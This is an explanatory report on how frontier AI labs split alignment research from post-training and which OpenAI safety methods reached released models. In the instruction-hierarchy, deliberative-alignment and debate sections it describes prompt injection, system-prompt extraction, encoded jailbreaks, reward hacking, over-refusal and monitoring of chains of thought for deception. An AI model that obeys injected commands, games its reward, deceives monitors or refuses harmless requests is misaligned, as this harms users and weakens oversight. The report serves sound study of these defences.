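# Alignment research teams and post-training teams at frontier AI labs: how they are divided and what the division explains

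## Who does what between a safety idea and a released model

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Anthropic, which makes Claude. All three employ researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Many of these researchers usually don't decide how the lab trains the model it sells. That is the job of a post-training team, which turns a raw model into a product.

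Alignment researchers have spent years on ways to supervise AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. One of the main proposals, debate, dates from 2018. Outsiders can name few such methods that a lab has demonstrably used to train a released model. One possible reason is that the people who invent these methods work on a different team from the people who could use them. There are other possible reasons, such as cost. Judging between them requires some knowledge of how a lab makes a model and who makes which decisions.

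### From raw text to a released model

In the first stage of building a large language model, called pretraining, a lab trains a neural network on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The final run can take more than a month on thousands of chips, according to O'Reilly Radar, so nobody repeats it just to try out an idea. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is close to useless as an assistant. If asked why people like golden retrievers, it may reply with similar questions about poodles, because many web pages look like that.

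A pretraining team usually chooses the architecture and the data. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, the researcher Colin Raffel suspects that many frontier models come from semi-isolated teams, with one deciding what to train, another supplying the data and a third running the machines, but he doubts that the work really divides so neatly.

Post-training is everything the lab does to the model after that to shape its behavior. The classic version has three steps, which OpenAI set out in March 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT:

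1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. Reward modeling. People compare several responses to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any response.
3. Reinforcement learning (RL). The main model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

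The post-training team chooses the training recipe for all three steps: the data, the reward signals, the order of the stages and the settings. Oversight research applies mostly to the last two steps, training the reward model and RL. If the people comparing two responses can't tell which one is better, the reward model learns their mistakes, and RL then teaches the main model to exploit them.

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026), by Lambert and Timbers, who both built open models at the research institute Ai2, traces how much post-training recipes have grown since 2022. For several 2026 models, the lab first trains a set of specialist "teachers", each with SFT and then RL in one domain such as math or coding. A general "student" model then writes its own answers, and training moves its prediction for every token toward the relevant teacher's. (This minimizes the average of log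 p(student) − log p(teacher) over the tokens the student writes, which is the reverse KL divergence.) DeepSeek V4, from April 2026, merges at least ten specialists this way.

The scheme lets a lab spread post-training over many groups, and in the recipe for Xiaomi's MiMo Flash one of the specialists covers safety. But in *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, an episode of Lambert's Interconnects podcast, Lambert says NVIDIA found that teachers with substantially different training pipelines merged badly. This happened because NVIDIA had developed the teachers and student in parallel. A safety group that built its own specialist separately could have the same problem.

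Before release, an evaluation team tests what dangerous things the model can do, how easily a user can talk it out of its rules, and how often it misbehaves. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party training run assessments* mentions the practical complaint that such tests need the final or near-final model, so time spent testing delays the release. (Apollo is an outside organization that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers.) Then somebody approves the release. It is hard to learn from job postings who that is or whose objection could stop it, because the postings describe people who measure risks and people who reduce them, but not the person who makes this decision.

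Fixing a model afterwards is also slow. In Google's podcast episode *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, Ferreira, a technical lead on the Gemini safety team, said that blocking the exact wording of a harmful request is quick but brittle. He said a "tail patch", a small extra round of training on top of finished post-training, takes weeks because staff have to design the steps, build the datasets and deploy the result, not because the training run is long. Since even a small patch takes weeks, a new oversight method that changes how the lab grades everything is a lot to ask for.

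### Four kinds of team

The post-training team is responsible for the training recipe. OpenAI's job posting *Agent Post-Training, Personality* lists duties ranging from building evaluations and training data to improving reward models and RL objectives. Anthropic's posting *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* also lists working with research teams to turn emerging techniques into production-ready versions, so the handover from research to production is part of the job there, at least on paper.

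A safety-training team builds the safety data and rewards for the next release, contributing to the training recipe without owning it. For example, OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role involves turning real failures of AI agents into repeatable safety signals and working with post-training staff to get fixes into large training runs.

An alignment research team studies how to make present or future models pursue intended goals but has no authority over the training recipe. The mandate in OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* is to understand misalignment risks "far in advance of when they can pose harm". Farquhar and Shah (2026) concede in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that focusing on future systems has likely made their alignment team at Google DeepMind late to useful work on present ones.

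An evaluation team measures what a model can do and how it behaves. In principle it leaves changing the model to others, but real teams often do work from more than one category. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* describes a Preparedness team that measures dangerous capabilities and also keeps safeguards on track. Anthropic's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* describes people who invent training methods and also help integrate them into production models. The Anthropic role is hard to reconcile with any theory that strictly separates the people who invent methods from those who own the training recipe.

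### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that let weaker supervisors, human or AI, judge and train systems whose work they cannot fully check. For example, a human rater who has an hour to grade ten thousand lines of code written by a model will miss things. Google DeepMind calls these methods amplified oversight. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the aim as letting weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training.

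Three approaches come up most often:

- In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a judge weighs the arguments instead of solving the underlying task.
- A critique model points out flaws in another model's answer, so that the rater doesn't have to find them unaided.
- In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from the imperfect labels of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it picks up what the supervisor meant and not the supervisor's errors.

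Early research on debate mostly tested whether it helps a judge reach the right answer, rather than whether it trains a better model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gets closer to the second question by testing debate as a way to produce reward labels for answers from a model stronger than the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests debate in actual RL with AI feedback, where it reduced reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score without doing what the grader wanted. In an earlier training study, accuracy rose but reward hacking got worse. In September 2026, the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* still rated the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and judged it premature to rank oversight methods for production agents.

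So a sensible post-training team could look at debate in late 2026 and decide to wait. The method's immaturity could explain why labs don't visibly use it, regardless of how their teams are organized, though this doesn't show that immaturity is the real reason.

### What counts as shipping

People mean very different things when they say a safety method "shipped," so it helps to separate four levels of use. An example is an invented method called cross-questioning, in which a second model poses follow-up questions to the first about its answer and counts the contradictions.

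1. Published only. The lab's researchers show in a paper that contradictions predict wrong answers. The released model would be exactly the same if they had never written it.
2. Used in evaluation or monitoring. The lab cross-questions the finished model before release, or spot-checks live conversations. It learns something about the model, but the method does not train it.
3. Used to make labels or data. Raters see the contradiction counts when they choose the better of two answers, or staff use the counts to throw out bad training examples. The method has now influenced the model, though only through a dataset.
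4. Part of the training recipe. During RL, every contradiction lowers the model's reward.

Only methods at the fourth level can be called "shipped" without qualification. The levels measure how close a method gets to training, not how much good it does. A monitor that catches a dangerous agent is at the second level and may matter more than a minor term in the reward. OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety Oversight* describes such work. The team develops monitor models that detect misuse and misalignment, and its research includes scalable oversight.

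The experiments in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* closely imitated a production training pipeline for models similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, but they were still experiments, not production training.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim examined here is that oversight methods rarely reach released models because the people who invent them don't control the post-training recipe. An inventor can write a paper alone, but adding the method to the recipe takes compute, engineering time and a slot in the schedule, and another team controls all three. That team is responsible for the next model, so it takes the blame if the method breaks something, but it may get no credit if the method prevents a problem that would have appeared two years later.

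Common advice on running training teams makes this more plausible. Lambert's Interconnects article *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, which draws partly on off-the-record conversations with lab leaders, recommends keeping long-term research separate from the teams that build models, since otherwise nobody will prioritize it. It also warns against letting in teams that try to force their way into the final product. This is good advice for shipping a strong model on time, but it means that an alignment researcher with a promising method starts out as another outsider asking for their work to be included in the model.

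There are at least five rival explanations:

- Cost: the method takes too much compute, human labor or waiting time.
- Immaturity: it doesn't yet work well enough on a frontier model.
- No present need: people can still check enough of what current models do.
- Competing constraints: it works, but it harms something else the model has to do well.
- Nondisclosure: it did ship, and the lab hasn't told anyone.

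Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, gave versions of several of these reasons on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025. Shah said a lab might pass on a safety method because of compute, latency or complexity. A new dataset is fairly easy to add to post-training, but sometimes it makes the model worse at something unrelated and the lab can't use it. Shah concluded that companies are well motivated but can only do a few things. A senior employee has obvious reasons to prefer that account to one in which the company doesn't care, but outsiders could in principle check the specific obstacles.

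Reorganizations are the closest thing to an experimental test of these explanations. If ownership is the obstacle, methods should move up the levels after a lab puts their inventors and the owners of the training recipe under one leader, and labs with no separate alignment team should use more of them. If the obstacle is the burden of using a method, labs should adopt undemanding methods whoever invented them, and demanding ones should stall even when the post-training team invented them. If the methods are immature, the inventors' own follow-up papers should report problems.

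If labs leave a safety idea unused because they don't need it yet, we should see them ignore it for years, then adopt it quickly once the problem starts to hurt. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, fit this pattern fairly well. Shah recalled that Google DeepMind didn't try to stop them while its models were too weak for serious misuse, and began trying once the models were stronger. That shift could have happened without any change in team boundaries.

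Competing constraints would affect everyone's ideas, so a low adoption rate for oversight methods proves little unless it is compared with the rate for methods from capabilities researchers. Most of those presumably fail too. For Tülu 3, an open post-training project at Ai2 in 2024, the team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, hundreds of them from its own experimental runs, to arrive at one recipe.

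These explanations also overlap. Shah's example of a hard method to adopt was one that both reads a model's internals and changes the software around it, because it involves so many teams. The difficulty is partly the effort required and partly the division of labor, and a lab could reduce that effort by redrawing its teams.

### What outsiders can know

Some of the evidence is decent. It comes from labs' papers, job ads and blog posts about their teams, from former employees, and from memos obtained by reporters. Developers that release their models' weights, such as DeepSeek and NVIDIA, sometimes describe their training recipes in detail.

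The leading closed labs disclose much less. Lambert calls the structure of their training teams a closely guarded secret. Outsiders generally can't inspect the SFT datasets, the RL environments, the reward signals or the decisions staff make when something goes wrong mid-run, so Apollo Research wants independent assessors to have access to them. Tiengo Ferreira said on Google's podcast that some newer methods can fix a model's behavior within hours, but declined to give all the details because they are company property. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) noted that labs were increasingly keeping research findings internal.

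The public documents also have gaps. Author lists usually don't give people's teams, so readers can't tell from a list of forty names whether any of them is responsible for a training recipe. A job posting describes what a lab wants a new hire to do, but it doesn't prove that the team has the authority to do it.

Readers can easily infer too much from what labs don't publish. With a major release, labs usually publish a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. If the card doesn't mention debate, the lab may not have used it, or may have used it without saying so. Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that most of their amplified oversight team's effort was going into debate experiments that the team had not yet published, so a count of papers would not have included that work.

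## OpenAI safety methods that entered production training, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI published four safety methods that it also used to train released models: InstructGPT, the instruction hierarchy, rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment. If control of the training recipe determines which methods are used, the people who developed these four should have worked close to the people who controlled it, and they mostly did. But each method also fixed an obvious problem with the product at the time, which makes it much harder to tell whether the developers' position explains why their methods were adopted.

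### InstructGPT

GPT-3, the model behind OpenAI's API, was only pretrained, so it was bad at following instructions. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Alignment team, gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might start on gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting what a web page would contain. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

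*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions using supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts for the supervised fine-tuning. The contractors also wrote most of the prompts.

To provide training data for the reward model, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, most of which came from customers trying out an earlier version of the language model. Training minimized −log σ(r₁ − r₂) over pairs of responses, where r₁ is the reward model's score for the response the contractor preferred, r₂ is its score for the other, and σ is the logistic function. The gap between two scores thus became a prediction of how likely a person is to prefer one response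 to the other.

In the RL step, the model answered another 31,000 prompts, all from customers, and training maximized r − β log(π/π₀). Here r is the reward model's score, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the SFT model give to the response. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the model for moving far from the SFT model, since it could otherwise learn to produce odd text that scores well.

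Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. When answers had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The safety results were more mixed. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and when users asked for toxic text, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did because it followed instructions better. Ouyang and colleagues had prioritized helpfulness during training and left harmful requests for later. OpenAI's first shipped alignment method was therefore largely a way to make the product usable.

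RL also lowered the model's scores on reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss of capability an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they added a term to the RL objective, γ log π(x), that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text x. This recovered most of the loss, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Raising β, the obvious alternative, lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

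"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption" and presented its own method as a low-tax one. The RL run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), compared with 3,640 to pretrain GPT-3.

OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API in January 2022, before the InstructGPT paper came out in March. The models had been in beta for more than a year, according to the announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The deployed versions used the same human feedback as the models in the paper but a slightly different training method. OpenAI said the release was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

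InstructGPT was a joint project of the OpenAI Alignment team, led by Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, according to a footnote in the paper. So in 2022 an alignment research team effectively designed the post-training for the lab's main product. That was probably easier than it would be now, since GPT-3 had no elaborate post-training for another team to defend.

### Post-training becomes its own job

The arrangement didn't last. In August 2022 Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, described two kinds of alignment team at OpenAI in the post *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. One kind did "practical alignment", which meant making the deployed models as aligned as possible. The other did "scalable alignment", research on models too capable for humans to supervise. Hilton wrote that the teams worked closely together, and put alignment research at roughly 30 people against 100 in capabilities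 research. (In March 2026 he added a warning that many of the post's claims no longer hold and that OpenAI's leaders tend to mislead. The warning is mostly about the company's intentions, and there's no obvious reason to doubt his account of which teams existed.)

John Schulman, another co-author of the InstructGPT paper, led the creation of ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, and co-led a post-training team from 2022 to 2024. The team developed the models for ChatGPT and the API, according to his biography at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). He still led it when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in May 2024. Post-training had also grown well beyond alignment. Schulman later gave a seminar with Barret Zoph, OpenAI's vice president of research for post-training, and the abstract at Stanford HAI divides post-training into tuning the model for conversation,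 addressing alignment issues and optimizing for large-scale deployment.

Within about two years, work that had begun as an alignment project belonged to a product-facing team with alignment as one of its concerns. It isn't clear how many of the people moved with it. Schulman, the head of post-training, left for Anthropic in August 2024 "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" (Fortune, 2024). That suggests post-training no longer meant what it had in 2022, since he would otherwise have had less reason to change employers to work on alignment. But he also said he wanted to return to hands-on technical work, and many managers leave for that reason alone.

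Meanwhile Safety Systems, a safety-training team, had taken on much of the work of training models to refuse the right requests. Lilian Weng headed it until Johannes Heidecke took over in 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. At least one of them co-wrote the paper on each of the three later methods.

### The instruction hierarchy and rule-based rewards

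The instruction hierarchy is a response to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that a model will read. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger, and an AI assistant that treats all text alike may obey it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give priority to the developer's instructions, then the user's, then any found in a web page or tool output. They automatically generated training examples in which the correct response was to comply with harmless instructions, such as a request to answer in Spanish, and to answer as if hostile ones were absent. Defense against attempts to extract the developer's hidden prompt improved by 63%, and robustness to jailbreaks rose by over 30% even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused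 or ignored some innocent requests, which Wallace and colleagues expected to fix with more data.

This method clearly reached the training recipe. In the system card for o1, its first full reasoning model, OpenAI (2024) said that developers could now attach their own message to every prompt, which might let them get around the model's safeguards. OpenAI therefore used examples of conflicting messages to train o1 to put its own system messages above developers' messages, and developers' above users'. In one test, a system message told the model to act as a math tutor and not give away the answer, and the user tried to trick it into doing so. GPT-4o resisted 33% of the time and o1 95%. But o1 scored lower than GPT-4o, 0.70 against 0.82, on a test of protecting a secret phrase from a developer's tricks. The paper on the method doesn't list its authors' teams. Weng and Heidecke are both authors,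 which suggests the work came from Safety Systems, but the lead authors' teams are unknown.

Rule-based rewards reduce the need for human safety labels, which are expensive and go out of date. In one experiment described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024), some annotators favored answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country. Correcting such mistakes often means paying people to label the data again. Mu and colleagues instead broke the policy into small yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental", and had a language model estimate the probability φ that each was true. A weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the reward model's score during RL: total reward = reward model score + Σ wᵢφᵢ. When the policy changes, staff edit the rules.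 The team needed only 518 hand-labeled responses to tune the grader's prompts. On a score that combines safety and usefulness, the method reached 97.1, against 91.7 for training on human safety feedback. A model trained purely for helpfulness got 95.8, so by this measure the human safety data made the model worse, because it caused too many refusals. The grader has to be a strong model. The largest one judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest 44%.

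Mu and colleagues present their method for use in a production chatbot that the lab periodically retrains to match an updated policy, but they tested it on a simplified policy, so the experiments don't prove that any particular release used it. The method very likely did reach production. The Next Web lists rule-based reward systems as part of Heidecke's work at OpenAI. The paper doesn't list teams, but its ten authors include Weng and Heidecke, successive heads of Safety Systems, and Schulman, co-lead of post-training, so people close to the production training recipe worked on it.

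### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI published deliberative alignment in December 2024 as its way of aligning the o-series, the reasoning models that began with o1. Earlier models had two weaknesses, according to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). They had to answer at once, however tricky the request, and they never saw the safety policy itself. They had to work it out from thousands of labeled examples, a bit like learning the tax code by looking at other people's returns. In the new method, the model learns the text of the policy and practices reasoning about it:

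1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data at all.
2. Staff give this model a set of prompts sorted by safety category, and put the relevant part of the policy in front of each one. The model writes out its chain of thought and an answer, often citing the policy as it goes.
3. A second model, which can also see the policy, scores the results and filters out the bad ones.
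4. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the prompts and uses what remains for SFT. The model now has to produce policy-based reasoning without having the policy in front of it, so it ends up memorizing the contents.
5. In RL, the second model scores new answers against the policy, and the scores serve as an additional reward.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution code how to take payments for a porn site without being traced by the police, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, identifies the encoding as a trick, and recalls that the policy forbids helping people evade the police. It then refuses.

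No human writes or labels any of the answers. This saves money, and OpenAI's researchers give a second reason in the full paper: as models improve, fewer people are qualified to label their work. The same worry motivates scalable oversight, but this method addresses it only for questions that a written policy can settle.

The o1 system card contains the main before-and-after numbers. Each is the share of responses that passed.

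| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe output on a deliberately hard set of harmful requests | 0.713 | 0.92 |
| No unsafe output in toxic conversations from real users | 0.945 | 0.98 |
| Helps with harmless requests that sound dangerous ("How can I kill a Python process?") | 0.924 | 0.94 |
| Helps with harmless requests that include an image | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| No unsafe output on harmful requests that include an image | 0.99 | 0.96 |

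Training a model to refuse more harmful requests usually makes it refuse more harmless ones too. Here the model improved on both measures in every row but the last, where it became slightly less safe but made far fewer needless refusals. The comparison can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, and a model that thinks before answering might have done better on these tests even with the old safety training.

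The method also addresses a narrow problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thought it worked well for "mundane safety", but wrote that relying on it as a primary alignment strategy would scare him. If a model's goals are wrong, teaching it to reason carefully about a rulebook doesn't correct them, and the method doesn't try to deal with deception. He also pointed out that people had designed the test jailbreaks to beat models that don't reason about policy, so harder ones were bound to follow. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, called the paper neat and a straightforward extension of existing technology. That straightforwardness appeals to a post-training team because it means less can go wrong.

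OpenAI's announcement lists 15 authors but no teams. The list includes Heidecke; Saachi Jain, who became interim head of Safety Systems in 2026; Mia Glaese, who took charge of the combined research and safety organization in the same reshuffle; and Jason Wei, best known for general research on chain-of-thought reasoning. The project therefore seems to have drawn on people from both safety and capabilities.

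Other researchers were still building on this work in 2026. Anthropic used the SFT stage of deliberative alignment as a baseline when testing a newer way to teach a model its specification. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extended the instruction hierarchy to five levels. Neither shows whether OpenAI's own 2026 models are still trained with these methods.

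### Position or usefulness?

At first sight, the record supports the ownership theory fairly well. The InstructGPT team wrote the recipe, and the heads of the team that supplied safety training co-wrote the 2024 methods.

But these four cases are closer to two independent ones, an alignment team in 2022 and a cluster of people around Safety Systems in 2024. Heidecke and his colleague Alex Beutel co-wrote all three 2024 papers, and several others, including Weng, Eric Wallace and Alec Helyar, co-wrote two. All four methods also shipped, so we can't learn from them whether similar methods from similarly placed people failed.

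OpenAI's earlier alignment research provides some of the missing examples of work that did not enter production. In January 2022, when the company announced that it had never before applied this research to its product, it cited three earlier papers. A 2017 paper introduced RL from human preferences for video games and simulated robots. A 2020 paper used human feedback to train models to summarize, and a 2021 paper had a model summarize entire books, a task that people find hard to check directly.

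Five of the book paper's seven authors also worked on InstructGPT. Largely the same people at the same lab therefore produced both a method that became the API default within months and one that had not reached the product. Their distance from the training recipe can't explain much of that difference. The two methods differed in demand, since nearly every API customer wanted a model that follows instructions, while few needed a way to supervise summaries of novels. This favors the "no present need" explanation, though it is only one comparison, and book summarization may have been less ready because it was a demonstration on a single task.

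OpenAI researchers helped invent RL from human feedback in 2017, but it entered the product more than four years later. In between, the company began selling the public a language model that didn't do what customers asked.

The o1 release contains a similar contrast. OpenAI trained the instruction hierarchy into the model because of a new product feature. For the same system card, it built a monitor that checked o1's chains of thought for signs of deception, a worry that mostly concerns future models. The monitor flagged 0.17% of about 100,000 responses. OpenAI presented it as ongoing research and used it only for evaluation. This is weaker evidence than the book paper, since a monitor can be useful without becoming part of training.

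Resource requirements support the same conclusion. All four methods used little of what post-training teams are short of, such as compute and human data. RL for InstructGPT took under 2% of the compute used for pretraining, rule-based rewards need a few hundred labels, and deliberative alignment needs no human-written answers. The 2024 methods also fit into existing training steps, as extra SFT data or another term in the reward. Deliberative alignment does require the model to reason before it answers, which would have added substantial compute for GPT-4o, but OpenAI had already accepted that added compute in o1 to improve math and coding. Debate requires much more, since each reward takes several model outputs and a judgment, and users might not notice the benefit.

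OpenAI's Superalignment team, which produced weak-to-strong training and the code critic CriticGPT, doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. The team was both further from production than Safety Systems and working on problems further in the future.

People's position in the lab probably still affects which problems they choose. Ouyang and colleagues trained on prompts from OpenAI's own customers, so they could see where GPT-3 was failing. One of the jailbreak tests for o1 used attacks that staff had found in ChatGPT traffic. Deliberative alignment began with a helpful-only version of an unreleased reasoning model. Few people outside the lab could have used that model, and perhaps not all the teams inside it could have either. People near production have better data on current faults and better access to the models that have them, which helps explain why they invent fixes for those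 faults and why the fixes ship.

If position works that way, reorganizing the teams might disappoint people who want debate in the training recipe. An oversight researcher who moved into post-training would gain influence over the recipe, but would also face urgent problems that debate doesn't solve, and could easily end up working on refusals instead. To tell the explanations apart, we'd need a method with no immediate product benefit whose inventors sat next to the people in charge of the recipe. None of OpenAI's four methods meets both conditions.

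## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team solely to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It is the clearest example of a lab keeping an alignment research team separate from the training of its products. The team lasted ten months. Its two leaders then left, one complaining publicly, and critics took this as proof that OpenAI wasn't serious about safety. They may be right, but that wouldn't establish whether the team had production-ready methods that somebody rejected.

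### The mandate and the 20% pledge

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had co-led the team behind InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. To trust such a system, OpenAI would need ways to train it on tasks that people can't easily grade and ways to search its behavior and internals for problems. Staff would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether the lab's checks caught them.

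Most of the previous alignment team joined, according to a tweet by Leike quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Most of OpenAI's original alignment group therefore now officially worked on future models. This research was in addition to OpenAI's existing work on making ChatGPT safer. OpenAI also wrote that it expected "many teams" to contribute, from inventing methods to scaling them up for deployment, so the plan assumed from the start that people outside the team would help put the results into products.

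OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The percentage applied only to what the company had secured by July 2023, so the pledge was much smaller than 20% of OpenAI's compute, which is how it often gets shortened. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the pledge was worth 20 units in total, or an average of 5 a year, even if the company later bought another 300. OpenAI could arguably also count compute that other teams spent on aligning superintelligence, because the pledge was for that problem and the Superalignment team was only the "chief basic research bet" on it. Leike still thought the pledge generous, and tweeted that 20% "is not a small amount".

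### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team's best-known paper came out in December 2023. Nobody can test directly yet how well people would supervise models smarter than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and checked how well a much larger one could learn from it:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task. Its answers to new questions became the "weak labels", mistakes included.
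2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score served as the ceiling, meaning what the large model can do with proper supervision.

The student can avoid copying the small model's mistakes if it already understands the task from pretraining, because the weak labels then only have to point it to the right task. To measure how far this works, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

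PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so the student recovered half the gap. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than the small model that supervised it, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

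The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 standard language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly at GPT-2's level. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when the weak label disagrees. This raised the recovered share to nearly 80%, which in the example above would take the student from 75% to 84%.

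On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors were almost useless, but results improved with a chain of models, each supervising the next size up.

The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a human rater would prefer, using the data OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The chain of models didn't help. An extra round of training on the text of the responses, without the raters' preferences, added about 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers reached 30–40% only by also using the correct labels to choose when to stop training. They admitted this was cheating, since someone supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have those labels.

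Reward modeling was the only one of the three tasks that was a step in training a released model, and the method did worst on it. Burns and colleagues left out the RL step that normally follows, so they didn't test whether a model would exploit the reward model's mistakes. They described their methods as proofs of concept "rather than practical solutions we recommend deploying today".

Even a much better result would have been of little immediate use to the post-training team. That team already had the human preference labels, which were the "correct" labels in the experiment, so a perfect PGR would only have produced a reward model as good as the one it could already train. Burns and colleagues did note that aligning current models would be more convenient if weak supervision were enough. But at a PGR of 10%, a lab would lose most of the gain from using a bigger reward model.

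*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical bounds on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor must itself be fairly good, and that too much training makes the student overfit to the weak labels. Burns and colleagues had already found such overfitting in their experiments. When the student was much bigger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the ChatGPT data often began to fall before it had gone through the training set once. On the public evidence, weak-to-strong training reached only the first level of use, publication.

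### CriticGPT

The team's other major result addressed a problem that the post-training team already had. ChatGPT's coding mistakes had become subtle enough that the people rating its answers missed some of them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write critiques that raters could read before judging an answer (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). In one example, a function was meant to open only files inside a folder called "safedir", but it just checked whether the file's path began with that folder's name. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass too.

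Training a critic is difficult because raters who miss a bug can't tell whether a critique has found it. The researchers therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, record what they had done, and then rank several critiques of the code. Since the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily see which critiques had caught it. To keep the bugs hard, the researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic missed each one at least one time in three. They then trained the critic in much the same way as ChatGPT. Critics trained without the code with inserted bugs did far worse.

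Critiques that list more problems catch more real bugs but also raise more false alarms. To control this tradeoff, the system generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest total of its reward model score plus a fixed bonus for each problem it highlights. Raising the bonus makes the critiques more thorough but less reliable.

The contractors compared with CriticGPT had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did, and raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time, but the sources disagree on what the alternative was. The paper's abstract says it was human critiques, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024)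 says it was ChatGPT's critiques.

Raters preferred critiques written by contractors with CriticGPT's help to those written by unassisted contractors more than 60% of the time. Contractors using CriticGPT also reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Where the critic flagged a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. This comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Still, the critic found hundreds of errors in the training data.

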